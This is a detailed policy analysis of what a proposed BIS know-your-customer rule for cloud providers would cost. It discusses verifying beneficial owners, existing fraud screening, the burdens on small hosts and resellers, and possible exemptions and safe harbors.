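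Ownership information is hard to get because most of it is private. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition told BIS that cloud providers rarely ask for it and that customers regard it as commercially sensitive. The coalition also said that even a publicly listed company discloses only its direct shareholders. In December 2023, FinCEN (2023) wrote that the United States had no central or complete record of who owns companies. A provider would therefore have to ask even American customers, such as Delaware companies, about their owners to learn whether any are foreign.

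Indirect holdings make verification harder. Suppose a Dutch software company rents servers from an American host. A Cypriot holding company owns 60 percent of the Dutch company, and one investor owns half of the holding company. Multiplying the two shares gives the investor an indirect stake of 30 percent, above the 25 percent threshold for beneficial owners. If the investor owned only 40 percent of the holding company, the indirect stake would be 24 percent, below the threshold. But if other rights still gave the investor control of the holding company, the investor would control its entire 60 percent stake. The proposed rule does not say how to count indirect stakes. The host would need Dutch and Cypriot records, and possibly a shareholder agreement that neither country publishes.

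Software helps with part of this. Veriff sells company checks that use commercial registers in more than 300 jurisdictions to report ownership structure, but it does not publish the price. A register may show only that a holding company owns the shares, so the host still has to find out who owns the holding company. A register also can't establish who has "substantial control," the other test of a beneficial owner, because that depends on facts inside the company. When FinCEN wrote a 2022 rule requiring companies to report their owners to the government, one commenter objected to the burden of working through the definition of substantial control (FinCEN, 2022).

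Banks may accept a customer's own statement about who its owners are, unless they know of facts that cast doubt on it, and need only verify the identities of the people named. The cloud proposal has no such provision. It requires a "reasonable belief" about the identity of every beneficial owner, so a cautious provider might conclude that it has to investigate the ownership itself. BIS could remove much of this cost by copying the bank provision into a final rule, but a dishonest company could then name the wrong people.

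Providers would also have to recheck this information periodically. The coalition considers full compliance "practically impossible," which seems too strong, because each provider could set its own schedule according to risk. If a host spent 40 minutes a year rechecking each company, it would pay about $79 per company at BIS's wage. BIS's estimate omits this cost because it covers only new accounts.

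Under a new FinCEN order, banks no longer have to identify and verify a company's owners each time it opens another account. They do so once per customer and update the information only when risk or new facts call for it, LexBlog reports.

### The comparison with global banks

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition compared BIS's estimate of 20 minutes and $39 with a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, which sells compliance software. In the survey, a single customer review took between 31 and 210 days and cost between $500 and $4,500. The coalition described these figures as orders of magnitude higher than BIS's.

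The reviews in the survey must mainly concern companies, investment funds and other institutions, for which a bank has to trace ownership and judge the risk of money laundering. They take far more staff time than ordinary sign-ups. Nearly all the banks (97 percent) had between 500 and 3,000 full-time employees working on customer checks, and most carried out between 2,000 and 4,000 reviews a month. Even a bank with 500 of these employees and 4,000 reviews a month would have one employee for every eight reviews, or about 20 hours of work per review. At FinCEN's two minutes per account, one employee could handle more than 4,000 ordinary sign-ups in a month.

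The figures in days are also misleading, because most of a 210-day review must be waiting, often for the client to send documents. At $48.95 an hour, $4,500 pays for about 92 hours of work, or less than 12 working days. BIS's 20 minutes are working time, so the coalition was comparing working time with elapsed time. Fenergo also has an interest in high figures, because it sells software marketed as reducing them, just as the sellers of identity checks have an interest in making verification look cheap.

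The survey is almost irrelevant to the cost of verifying a developer who rents one server. It is more relevant to a cloud provider's largest corporate customers, some of which have ownership structures as complicated as those of a bank's clients. $500 is a believable cost for verifying such a customer. It would be small compared with the value of the contract, and the provider's sales staff and lawyers would already be dealing with the customer.

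### Keeping the records

A provider could keep a description of each identity document instead of a copy, so it would not have to store passport scans. Storage space costs very little, especially for a company that rents it out. Protecting the records costs more, and the coalition says providers would need additional secure systems to do it. BIS listed "a secure recordkeeping system" as part of the task but gave no cost for it.

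Companies that sell identity checks will store some of the records for their clients. Stripe stores the documents and selfies so that they never reach the client's systems, and advises clients to keep only a reference to each check. Veriff deletes session data after three to six months under its standard plans and charges $0.30 per check to keep it for two more years.

That does not match the proposed rule, which counts its two years from the closing of the account. If a customer stays for four years, the provider would have to keep the records for at least six. Six years of storage would still cost only about $0.90 if Veriff sold further extensions at the same rate. But the provider would have to keep the log of internet addresses itself, since the seller deals with the customer only during the check.

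### An average cost per account

BIS published no breakdown of cloud customers into individuals and companies, so any average cost depends on an assumed mix. Suppose a host opens 1,000 foreign accounts in a year, 950 for individuals and 50 for companies. Software approves 850 of the individuals and sends the other 100 to an employee, about the same rate as the best product in GSA's test.

Each automated check costs $2, enough to cover Stripe's fee or Veriff's $1.39 plan with two years of extra storage. A manual review adds 20 minutes of staff time at BIS's wage, bringing the total to $41. Verifying a company takes 80 minutes of staff time and automated checks on two owners, for a total of $161. The host spends $1,700 on individuals who need only the automated check, $4,100 on those who also need a manual review, and $8,050 on companies. The total is $13,850, or about $14 per account. Companies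 make up 5 percent of the accounts and 58 percent of the cost.

The average changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Average cost per account |
|---|---|
| No change | $14 |
| Staff cost $48.95 an hour, as in FinCEN's estimate | $7 |
| The seller does the manual reviews, within the $2 fee | $10 |
| The software rejects 53.1 percent of individuals, like the worst product in GSA's test | $30 |
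| Each company costs $500, the low end of the Fenergo survey | $31 |
| A fifth of the customers are companies | $37 |
| Each company costs $4,500, the high end of the Fenergo survey | $231 |

None of these figures includes the cost of setting up the system or rechecking customers later. Without those costs, BIS's $39 is too high for a host that serves mostly individuals, about right for one where 21 percent of new foreign customers are companies, and too low for one that sells mainly to businesses. If all of a provider's new customers were companies, and each took FinCEN's 80 minutes to verify, the average would be $161, about four times BIS's figure.

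## How much of the work anti-fraud checks already do

The $14 average applies to a provider that starts with no checks. Real providers already screen new customers, because some never pay their bills and others use rented servers to attack people. The relevant figure for these providers is the rule's incremental cost, which is the amount it adds to what they would have spent anyway.

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that many US providers and their foreign resellers already collect the details on its list. But when it asked about current practice in 2021, commenters replied that providers collect no uniform set of data and normally require only an email address and a payment method. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition said that current sign-up systems collect, at most, what a provider needs for payments and invoices.

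### What providers check now

Avoiding unpaid bills is one of the main reasons providers screen customers. Customers who abuse a service often don't pay for it, according to NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), the presidential advisory report that critics of the rule cited. Someone with a stolen card can run up a large bill, for example by mining cryptocurrency, before the cardholder disputes the charge. Providers also have a legal reason to learn customers' names, since US sanctions law bars American companies from doing business with people on the Treasury's blocked list.

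The first checks are automatic. Providers try to block software that opens accounts in bulk, apply rules that catch known offenders, and work with payment processors to spot stolen cards. *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* (Kelly and Saade, 2025) draws on a year of meetings with a working group made up mainly of cloud providers. It describes how a provider combines the applicant's IP address, location, email domain, company details and payment details into a "fingerprint" of the person and the device. The provider then looks for inconsistencies, and may refuse an applicant whose mailing address and IP address are in different places. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of internet addresses that spammers and hackers use, advises hosts to turn away applicants who connect from a listed address or through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. These lookups are fast, but they only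 check the connection and don't identify the person using it.

Some providers also train a machine learning model on past accounts, labeled by whether they turned out to be fraudulent, to estimate how likely a new account is to be fraudulent. They use the model either to refuse applicants or to assign them a trust score. Applicants who look risky face more steps, which according to Kelly and Saade may include switching off a virtual private network so that the provider can see their true IP address, or holding a government identity document up to their camera. Only some providers ask for documents, and providers rarely hire another company to verify an applicant's identity in full.

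Screening continues after sign-up. Some providers limit how much computing power a new customer can use and raise the limit as the customer builds a record. Most providers cannot see what customers run, so they monitor billing history, patterns of use and complaints from outsiders. They also look for hijacked accounts, which criminals often break into with passwords stolen from another service. Many of these practices require money and expertise, and NSTAC thought small and mid-sized companies were unlikely to have the same resources as large ones.

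Most of this evidence comes from companies that the rule would cover. Amazon co-led the NSTAC report, according to The Record, and Microsoft paid for part of Kelly and Saade's study. The industry describes its screening as extensive when it argues that the rule is unnecessary, and its sign-up systems as basic when it argues that the rule would be expensive. These claims can both be true, because the extensive checks mostly concern devices, payments and behavior, and a provider can do all of them well without learning who a customer is. The claims also come from different companies. Amazon backed the NSTAC report, while most of the coalition's members are small or medium-sized.

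### The comparison, item by item

The table compares the main duties in the proposed rule with current practice, as NSTAC, Kelly and Saade, the coalition and the 2021 commenters describe it.

| Duty toward foreign customers | Current practice | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Collect an email address | Providers normally require one | Already done |
| Collect the means and source of payment | Providers normally require a payment method | Already done |
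| Collect name, street address and telephone number | Some providers ask at sign-up | Partly done |
| Log IP addresses with the time of each access | Fraud systems use the address at sign-up | Partly done |
| Decide whether the customer is a US person | Fraud systems estimate location | Partly done |
| Identify beneficial owners | Providers rarely ask about them | New |
| Verify individuals | Some providers ask risky applicants for a document | Partly done |
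| Verify beneficial owners | Providers rarely know who they are | New |
| Restrict accounts that await verification | Some providers limit all new accounts | Partly done |
| Recheck customers periodically | Providers re-examine accounts that behave suspiciously | Partly done |
| Record the evidence and the resolution of discrepancies | Some providers keep account histories to train fraud models | Partly done |
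| Certify the program yearly and count failed verifications | Some providers have internal policies on abuse | New |
| Make foreign resellers run their own programs | Some providers vet resellers, including their identity | Partly done |

Only two of the thirteen duties are standard practice, and they are the two cheapest. One of them concerns payment details. Many online sellers leave card numbers with their payment processor, but a transaction number from the processor would probably satisfy the proposal, which lists card numbers, account numbers, transaction identifiers and several other items joined by "or".

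For names and addresses, "partly done" means that some firms collect them and others do not, so the firms that collect them have little left to do. For individual verification, it means that some firms check a few of their customers. A provider that asks one applicant in fifty for a passport has the necessary software, but it would still have to check every other foreign applicant.

The new duties are expensive, particularly for corporate customers. In the earlier example of a host with 950 individual and 50 corporate customers, the companies made up 58 percent of the cost. Fraud screening helps very little with identifying their owners. A company with a good payment record is a safe customer whoever owns it, so a provider has no commercial reason to find out who does.

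### Whether existing checks would count as verification

The best argument that the rule would be cheap to comply with is that it lets providers choose how to verify customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked whether it should require "email or payment verification" for all prospective customers, which suggests it saw confirming an email address or charging a card as a kind of verification. If so, a provider could describe its existing checks in a written program and change little else, at least for low-risk customers.

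Payment checks also provide some evidence of a customer's identity. A bank has usually verified the holder of an ordinary credit card, so the provider can partly rely on the bank's check when the card is in the customer's own name. The good practices listed in Kelly and Saade rely on this. They include refusing prepaid cards and cryptocurrency unless the payment comes through an accredited platform that must itself follow know-your-customer rules.

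The argument weakens because the provider must reasonably believe it knows the customer's "true identity." A confirmed email address shows only that someone controls an inbox, and a successful charge shows only that the card works. NSTAC lists prepaid cards and internet telephone numbers among the things attackers use briefly and throw away, and either could get through a simple sign-up check. If the card were stolen, the bank would have verified someone other than the customer. Section 7.302 of the proposal also has no provision letting a cloud provider rely on a bank's check.

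The stricter reading fits the text better. A provider that had only confirmed an email address would struggle to explain why it believed it knew a customer's true identity. A match between name, billing address, telephone number and card would be easier to defend if the customer were a student with one small server. BIS could settle the question by listing combinations of existing checks that are sufficient for low-risk accounts.

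If BIS accepted existing checks for every individual, which is the reading most favorable to the "already done" argument, the example host would save $5,800 of its $13,850 cost of checking customers, or 42 percent. It would still spend $8,050 on checking companies, in addition to any spending on software or paperwork.

### Scoring risk and documenting identity

Fraud screening aims to keep losses down at a reasonable price. A provider that thinks only about money will run an extra check when

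*chance that the account is fraudulent × loss if it is > cost of the check*

Suppose a host caps new accounts at $50 of unpaid use, and an automated document check costs $2. Even if the check caught every fraudster, it would save money only when the chance of fraud exceeded 4 percent. For the large majority of customers, the host would do better to skip the check and accept an occasional loss. If a customer wanted $5,000 worth of graphics processors, the check would be worth running once the chance of fraud exceeded 1 in 2,500. Providers limit new accounts because a limit is cheaper than an identity check and does part of the same job.

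The proposed rule would require verification based on whether a customer is foreign, so it would cover, for example, a foreign customer with a one-in-a-thousand chance of fraud but not an American with a one-in-five chance. Fraud systems mostly do not separate foreign customers from American ones. NSTAC reported that companies try to stop all kinds of abuse, wherever the abuser is, and often cannot tell for certain whether a user is foreign. Part of what providers now spend on identity checks therefore goes to checking people the rule does not cover.

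Mistakes could also cost a host far more under the proposed rule. A wrong approval in fraud screening costs the host up to $50, while a violation of the rule could bring a civil penalty of $250,000 or more. Even a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $250,000 penalty has an expected cost of $250, which would justify a good deal of extra checking. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argues that providers would "err on the side of caution" and demand documents from everyone, because the proposal does not specify how much checking each level of risk requires.

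The coalition overstates this somewhat. The proposal does not list approving one impostor after following sound procedures as a violation, and "reasonable belief" allows for some error. But a provider would have to show afterward that its procedures were sound, and a trust score of 0.97 from a model that nobody can fully explain is poor evidence of that. The provider would also need the required records for every foreign customer and a count of failed verifications. Fraud teams have no reason to keep such records for customers who paid and caused no trouble.

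### Which savings remain

Fraud screening is probably most valuable as a cheap way to recognize Americans. In the earlier example of a host with 9,000 new American customers a year, confirming by hand that they were American cost about $35,000. A provider that already compares billing address, telephone number and IP address could do this with software for almost nothing. This saving depends on BIS accepting such a comparison as "reasonable due diligence," which seems likely but is not certain.

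Providers that already ask risky applicants for identity documents would also save on setup, because they have done much of the work. The coalition says that most sign-up systems cannot accept identity documents or live images, and that adding this would require rebuilding the entire sign-up process. One of its members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of dedicated engineering work. The member's figure of more than $1 million would pay about four people for a year at BIS's managerial wage. This estimate comes from one unnamed company, and a provider could cut the cost by sending applicants to an identity-checking vendor's page.

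The saving on the checks themselves is small. Suppose the example host already verified the 50 riskiest of its 950 foreign individuals in a way that met the rule. If these customers passed the software check at the same rate as everyone else, the host would save about $300, or 2 percent of its yearly cost. If all 50 needed an employee's review, it would save $2,050, or 15 percent.

Checking customers accounts for $71.5 million of BIS's high estimate of $171.7 million a year. If present practice already covered all of those checks, about $100 million would remain, mostly for updating programs and processing reports. Fraud teams might absorb part of the updating, since they already revise their methods as attackers change theirs, but they do not currently report those revisions to the Commerce Department.

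These savings vary by provider. A provider that already scores sign-ups for risk, checks the documents of risky applicants and serves mostly individuals might spend only a few dollars more per foreign account. One that takes a card number and an email address, and sells mainly to companies, would have to build nearly all of its program. BIS's low case partly allowed for this difference by assuming that one firm in five already had an equivalent program. Nothing in the comments confirms that share, and an equivalent program would have to cover beneficial owners.

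### What the large providers asked for

The companies with the most developed fraud systems still raised objections to BIS's proposal. *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024) reports that Microsoft wanted the Commerce Department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and concentrate on a smaller set of data. *BSA’s Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers* (Friedman) reports that Amazon Web Services raised security concerns in one of nearly 500 comments on the proposal. Large companies have an interest in lighter rules, so their objections are weak evidence about the size of the cost, but the objections do suggest that the proposal would require more data than these companies now collect.

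Neither Microsoft nor the software association BSA rejected customer checks. BSA wrote that they can play an important role if they concentrate on the most capable AI models. A provider can afford to check carefully a customer who rents enough machines to train such a model, and has commercial reasons to do so. The White House wanted broader checks. According to The Record, it called them crucial for disrupting hackers who use commercial cloud services, and officials fought to keep the policy in the 2023 cybersecurity strategy despite industry pressure.

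### Safe harbors

The difference between a fraud check and a legal duty would shrink if BIS told providers which existing checks are good enough. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition proposed several such safe harbors, for providers whose terms let them suspend customers who break the law:

- Products aimed at individuals and small or medium-sized businesses would need no identity checks.
- For other products, a provider could treat a customer as American on the strength of an American IP address, an American billing address or the customer's own statement.
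- A provider could accept a foreign individual's statement of identity unless it had specific reasons to doubt it.
- For a foreign company, two good-faith requests for ownership information around sign-up, and further requests each year, would be enough.

Together these would bring the incremental cost close to zero for most providers, but they would also remove most of the rule. The first would exempt the cheap virtual servers that hackers rent, which are the main reason for the executive order. The second would let customers establish that they are American by ticking a box, though the proposal requires providers to do due diligence on that claim.

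A narrower version looks more defensible. BIS could accept an American billing address, telephone number and IP address as evidence that a customer is American, provided all three agree. Many fraud systems already check whether they do. A hacker could still fake all three, but that would take more than a false statement. This version would preserve the saving on American customers, and copying the bank provision on company owners would reduce the largest new cost.

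### The exemption

The proposed rule gives providers credit for existing work through an exemption for those that monitor accounts for abuse instead of verifying every foreign customer.

Large providers already do much of what the proposal requires. Before Kelly and Saade's study began, several of them drafted a list of good practices, which included using machine learning to score new accounts, examining risky ones before granting them computing power, acting on outside reports of abuse, measuring results and holding resellers accountable. The proposal requires similar measures and adds formal steps such as management approval and staff training. For a company with a mature fraud team, most of the new work would be documentation.

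Trade groups and researchers therefore prefer deterring abuse. SIIA, which represents software and information companies, asked BIS to focus on that instead of identifying customers. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that published Kelly and Saade's study, recommended reversing the proposal's presumption in favor of customer identification in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024).

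The coalition likes the idea but objects that the exemption as written would probably cost more than complying. It argues partly that the proposal's "red flags" include suspicious identity details, which a provider would have to collect in order to check. This argument is weak because the proposal offers the red flags as examples, and comparing an address with an IP address would already reveal some suspicious details.

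Uncertainty about the exemption process is a better reason. The department would judge whether a program is "sufficiently robust" without having published a standard. It would also face no deadline, so a provider could still be waiting for an answer near the end of the year allowed for compliance, and would then have to pay for a CIP as well as the program. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that if the department revoked a provider's exemption, the provider would immediately be in violation because it had no CIP. The institute asked BIS to publish the minimum elements of a program, pause the one-year compliance period for providers that apply in good faith, and let providers fix problems before losing an exemption. Without such assurances, Kelly and Saade expect providers to choose the CIP as the safer option.

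BIS's estimate covers seven tasks, which do not include applying for or keeping an exemption, but it shows how much an exemption could save. In the low case, a firm spends about $10,500 a year on checking customers, updating its CIP and certifying it. That would pay for 89 hours of a manager's time at $118 an hour. In the high case, the three tasks cost about $82,000, or nearly 700 hours. The exemption saves money only if the extra documentation, training, board meetings and correspondence take less time than that.

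A small host could easily spend 89 hours a year on a formal program, especially if it had no fraud team, so the coalition is probably right about many of its members. The exemption would save a provider with a million new foreign accounts a year up to $39 million on checks at BIS's price, or about $14 million at the average in the earlier example. Even a large compliance staff would cost less than either amount.

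A provider that joins a data-sharing consortium to strengthen its application could face higher costs. Kelly and Saade suggest that members could eventually use federated learning, in which each company trains a shared model on its own data and passes on only the resulting changes to the model. Customer records would stay with each company, but every member would need engineers to prepare its data and connect its systems. Once the consortium was running, it might give small firms tools and advice that would reduce their costs.

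The text is also inconsistent about what an exemption covers. One paragraph of section 7.306 lifts only the CIP and its reporting requirements, while another also lifts the department's compliance assessments. An exempt provider would save less if it still had to undergo assessments, so it would want to know which applies before spending money on an application. Each foreign reseller would need its own finding from the Secretary. The coalition asked BIS to extend a provider's exemption to all of its resellers, so that a company with hundreds of resellers would not have to make hundreds of requests.

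## Smaller providers and resellers

Under the proposed rule, every provider would have to write a customer identification program (CIP), add identity checks to its sign-up process and certify its program to the Commerce Department each year. A host with fifty foreign customers would have to do the same as one with five million. These costs are mostly fixed, so the cost per account would be highest for the firms with the fewest accounts.

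Suppose two hosts each spend $1 million to set up a customer verification system. One verifies 1,000 foreign accounts and the other verifies 1,000,000, so the set-up costs the small host $1,000 per account and the large host $1. If a server rents for $5 a month, the small host would need more than 16 years of rent from each customer to recover the $1,000. A large company would probably spend more than a small one, because it has more products and languages to cover, but not a thousand times more.

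Other fixed costs recur every year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's low-case estimate is that a firm spends 49 hours a year updating and certifying its CIP, at a cost of $6,601. For a host with 100 foreign customers, that is $66 per customer, more than the $60 a year each pays for a $5-a-month server. A host with a million foreign customers would pay about 4 cents per customer even at the high-case cost of $43,241.

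Refusing foreign customers would reduce a small host's compliance burden but not eliminate it. Section 7.302 requires every US provider to have a written customer identification program (CIP), and the host would still need a way to tell which applicants are foreign.

### The cost of setting up

BIS estimated that developing a CIP would take 80 hours of a manager's time, or $9,440. A member of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition estimated that a smaller company would need more than $1 million and a year of engineering, which in dollars is over a hundred times BIS's figure.

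BIS estimated only the cost of planning, in which a manager reviews the firm's products and their security risks, compares ways of verifying customers and decides how to limit the risks. The member's figure also covers building the system. BIS left out the cost of engineers and software, so its figure is much too low for a firm that has no identity checks today.

The $1 million figure is hard to assess because the coalition, also known as the i2Coalition, neither named the member nor broke the figure down. The coalition has more than 100 member brands, and a "smaller" member could still have an engineering department and several products to adapt. A host with $1 million in annual revenue would send applicants to a vendor's sign-up page or stop selling abroad rather than spend all its revenue on a page of its own.

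If one engineer spent three months (about 500 hours) connecting and testing a vendor's page, the work would cost $59,000 at BIS's managerial wage. This is a guess, but it is probably closer to what a small host would pay than either published figure.

| One-time cost | Per account, for 1,000 accounts | Per account, for 1,000,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| $9,440 (BIS, planning only) | $9.44 | $0.01 |
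| $59,000 (vendor's page, three months of engineering) | $59 | $0.06 |
| $1,000,000 (coalition member) | $1,000 | $1 |

Even $59 is four times the $14 average cost of a check in the earlier example. For a host with 1,000 accounts, the cost of setting up a system therefore matters more than the price of each check.

### The small-business analysis

The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires a US agency to consider how a proposed rule would affect small firms and whether an alternative would cost them less. BIS counted 1,791 telecommunications resellers with fewer than 500 employees, about 99 percent of the total, and all of them fall under the government's threshold for a small business in that industry. This count is weak evidence about small cloud providers because many of these resellers may not sell cloud services, and BIS acknowledged that it could not easily tell how many small firms are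 in the market.

The proposal's small-business analysis also understates the yearly paperwork. It allows a provider 8 to 24 hours to review the past year, update the CIP and submit the certification, while BIS's main cost estimate allows 49 to 341 hours for the same work. The 8 to 24 hours match only the manager's share of the certification, so they seem to leave out the updates and all of the lawyer's time.

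Besides its proposal, BIS considered issuing no rule and exempting all small firms. It rejected the exemption on the grounds that attackers could exploit unregulated small firms. Voci (2024), an opponent of the rule writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, says that small providers often cannot afford tools to prevent fraud and account takeovers. If so, hackers already have reason to choose small hosts, and would have more reason if those hosts were exempt from checking identities.

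The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not consider any option between fully covering small firms and fully exempting them, such as fewer duties or a later deadline. It pointed instead to the exemption for providers that run abuse-deterrence programs. Such a program would probably cost many small hosts more than a customer identification program (CIP).

### Who commented for small firms

The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy represents small firms inside the federal government and often challenges estimates like this one. There is no known letter from the office on the cloud proposal, but it did comment on a similar proposal that would require investment advisers to run CIPs. According to the office's *Advocacy Submits Comments on SEC and FinCEN Joint Proposed Rule* (2024), the agencies counted 389 small advisers using a size standard more than 25 years old, while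 the Small Business Administration's own standard gives over 17,000. In the letter itself, the SBA Office of Advocacy (2024) says it had raised a similar concern two months earlier about a related money-laundering rule. The cloud proposal has a comparable weakness, since BIS did not know how many small providers it would cover.

Trade groups argued on behalf of small firms but offered little data. Voci calls customer checks "cost prohibitive" for small businesses and new entrants, and argues that providers would have to set up whole compliance teams, as banks do. The comparison with banks is doubtful for a host with a few dozen foreign sign-ups a year, which would take a day or two of work at 20 minutes each. The argument is stronger for new entrants, which would have to file a certification before serving their first foreign customer and so would pay the fixed costs before earning any foreign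 revenue.

The Chamber of Commerce also has large cloud companies as members, and they would benefit from the same relief. In a joint letter, CCIA (2024) and ten other associations, including the Chamber and the coalition, ask BIS to rely on abuse-deterrence programs instead of CIPs, but they make no separate argument for small firms.

In its *Comments on E.O. 13984/E.O. 14110* (2024), the Digital Chamber, a blockchain industry group, discusses services that spread storage or computing over many independent operators. The group says that these operators are often small, lack the resources to comply, and may have no direct relationship with the people who use their machines. An operator that doesn't know its users could not ask them for a passport, even if it had the money to comply. But the group also argues that most blockchain products fall outside the definition of IaaS, because users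 cannot run software of their own choosing on them. Where that is true, the rules would not apply to the operators, and an explicit exclusion would mainly save them the cost of legal advice.

### Resellers in the United States

Resellers are often small, and their dependence on a supplier adds a further difficulty. Suppose a web agency in Ohio rents servers from a large cloud company and resells them to its clients, including a bakery chain in Brazil. The chain signs a contract with the agency and pays it, so the agency has the chain's name, address and payment details, but the cloud company may not know the chain exists.

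The Internet Infrastructure Coalition describes customer information as one of a reseller's most closely guarded assets, because a supplier that had the customer list could undercut the reseller. For example, if an agency resells a cloud company's servers to bakeries, the cloud company could offer the bakeries the same servers directly for less than the agency charges. The coalition fears that the proposed know-your-customer rule would force resellers to hand over their customers' details so that their suppliers could comply.

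When a US agency resells cloud services to a foreign bakery chain, the regulatory text does not clearly require the cloud company to verify the chain. The text defines a customer as someone who contracts with the provider, which makes the chain the agency's customer, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes that US resellers would verify their own customers. But the preamble also says that a provider need not verify an American's account unless part of the account is resold to a foreigner. This could mean that the cloud company must verify the chain too, in which case two firms would pay for the same check. BIS could prevent this by adding a sentence stating that the reseller's check is enough.

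A US reseller could save money by adopting its supplier's CIP, which the proposal allows if the supplier agrees. In BIS's low case, a firm with no foreign resellers spends about $12,000 a year on reading the rule, writing a CIP, checking customers, updating the CIP and certifying it. Writing the CIP accounts for only $1,256 of this. If the supplier also kept the CIP up to date, the reseller could save another $4,872, bringing the total saving to about half. In the high case, the reseller could save up to $40,880 of about $83,700. It would still have to check its own customers, keep the records and certify every year.

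The agency would save much more if the supplier also let it use the supplier's verification software, because it would not have to build its own system. The proposal does not require suppliers to offer this. Checks run on the supplier's system could also reveal the agency's customers to the supplier, unless the contract barred the supplier's sales staff from using the data or an outside vendor ran the checks.

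Law firm Miller & Chevalier advises small resellers to consider adopting a supplier's CIP. This is sensible for firms that only resell, but the regulatory text limits the option to them, so a host that owns some servers and rents the rest would apparently have to write its own. A large supplier's CIP may also suit a small reseller poorly. If the supplier relies on a fraud model trained on millions of accounts, a ten-person agency cannot follow the same procedure without access to the model.

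### Foreign resellers

If the agency were in São Paulo instead of Ohio, its American supplier would have to make sure that the agency ran a CIP and submit the agency's certification every year. The supplier would also have to notify the department before first supplying the agency, and produce the agency's CIP within ten calendar days if the department asked for it.

These filings would not normally name the agency's customers, although the customer numbers and markets in them are useful to a supplier that competes for the same business. However, if a customer trained an AI model large enough to report, the agency would have to identify that customer to its supplier. A reseller would least want to reveal customers who rent that much computing power.

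BIS is inconsistent about when the supplier must cut off a foreign reseller. Under the preamble, the supplier must end the relationship within 30 calendar days if there is evidence that the reseller has failed to maintain or carry out its CIP. Section 7.303 also directs the supplier to take steps to close the account on such evidence, but it requires termination within 30 days only if the supplier knows that the reseller has not fixed the problem, or if continuing would increase the risk of abuse.

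The difference matters to the reseller's customers. If the São Paulo agency had 500 clients, ending the relationship could cut them all off from their servers because of the agency's poor paperwork. The supplier would risk a penalty if it waited for proof, but if it acted on a weak complaint, it could lose the business and face a claim for breach of contract. BIS asked for comments on these contractual difficulties but did not estimate their cost.

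BIS's one-time allowance of 130 hours for teaching foreign resellers seems generous for a supplier with ten of them, at 13 hours each, but it gives a supplier with a thousand less than eight minutes each. A large supplier could reach many resellers with a template and a recorded course, but somebody would still have to review what each reseller sent back. If that took a manager one hour per reseller each year, reviewing a thousand resellers would cost $118,000, more than ten times BIS's high estimate of $11,000 per supplier for handling all reports.

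If supervising a foreign reseller took five hours a year, at a cost of $590, a supplier would do better to drop any reseller that earned it less than that. Small foreign resellers could therefore lose their American suppliers even if they had done nothing wrong.

### What the estimate leaves out

BIS left out foreign resellers' own compliance costs, but its figures for American firms allow a rough estimate. A foreign reseller that did the same five tasks at the same wages would spend between about $12,000 and $84,000 a year. If each spent the higher amount, about 2,050 resellers would add enough to the worldwide cost to double BIS's maximum of $172 million, compared with about 14,300 if each spent the lower amount.

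The number of foreign resellers is unknown. Large cloud companies advertise the size of their partner networks, but these totals include consultants and software makers, so they are an upper limit at best. A few thousand foreign resellers seems plausible for an industry that sells worldwide, which would put the omitted cost between tens of millions and a few hundred million dollars a year.

Lower wages in many countries would reduce this cost, as would the customer checks some resellers already do, but other factors would raise it. SIIA (2024) describes the duties on foreign resellers as nearly identical to those on US providers, but the option of adopting a supplier's CIP appears to cover only US resellers. Foreign resellers would also need to verify nearly all their customers. An Ohio agency with 2,000 clients might have 50 foreign ones, while almost all of the São Paulo agency's clients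 are foreign under the rule, including local businesses. At $14 per check, verifying 2,000 clients would cost the São Paulo agency $28,000.

American suppliers would bear some of this cost, because foreign resellers could ask them for larger discounts or buy from suppliers in countries that impose no such duties.

### Ways to reduce the burden

Small firms can already buy much of what they need to verify customers from outside vendors. Veriff's minimum charge is $49 a month, or $588 a year, which a host with a few dozen foreign sign-ups could afford. Using a vendor removes most of the cost of building a system, but the host must still connect the service, write procedures, handle doubtful cases and file the paperwork.

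Sharing procedures could also reduce the cost of writing them. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition calls it wasteful for every provider to create a different CIP. In BIS's high case, 1,837 firms spend $17.3 million writing their programs. If BIS or a trade group published a model CIP that a small host could adapt in ten hours, the cost would fall to about $2.2 million. The proposal already lets resellers use a supplier's program, and BIS could extend this to programs written by industry bodies.

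The Institute for Security and Technology has worked with the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that share information about attacks, to study a consortium that providers could join to deter abuse and potentially earn an exemption from the CIP requirement. As the proposal stands, membership only counts in a provider's favor, and each firm would still need its own program and its own finding from the Secretary. Exempting all members in good standing would save small firms more, provided the consortium expelled members that ignored abuse.

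A safe harbor would help small hosts with legal costs in particular, because they have no legal department to work out how much checking is enough. In BIS's low case, a lawyer spends 31 hours in the first year reading the rule, reviewing the CIP update and checking the certification, at a cost of $4,867. A short list of steps that BIS accepts as sufficient for small accounts would replace much of this work. Unlike the coalition's proposal to exempt mass-market products, the safe harbor would still require hosts to check customers who rent the cheap servers that hackers use.

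Giving small hosts more time to comply would help less than it seems. BIS expected to give providers up to a year, but the coalition member estimated that the engineering would take at least that long. Voci asks for at least two years after the department decides on a provider's application for an exemption, with no duty to build a CIP before then. At a 7 percent interest rate, postponing $1 million of spending by a year saves only about $65,000. Small hosts would benefit more from being able to wait until vendors had built products for the large providers and BIS had published its first guidance. However, hackers would also have longer to use hosts that had not yet started checking customers.

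Size thresholds would save small firms the most money and create the largest gap in coverage. A rule that exempted firms with fewer than 500 employees would leave out 99 percent of the resellers in BIS's count. The number of employees is also a poor measure of risk, because a company with ten employees can rent out thousands of servers through a website. Voci proposes tiers that would also reflect a provider's products, complexity and risk, and suggests sorting firms by the government's industry codes. The codes would not help much, because the one for web hosting also covers firms that process or enter data for clients. A threshold based on the number of foreign accounts would fit better, though a host near the threshold would have a reason to stop growing abroad. Thresholds based on computing power would serve a different purpose, identifying customers who can train large AI models.

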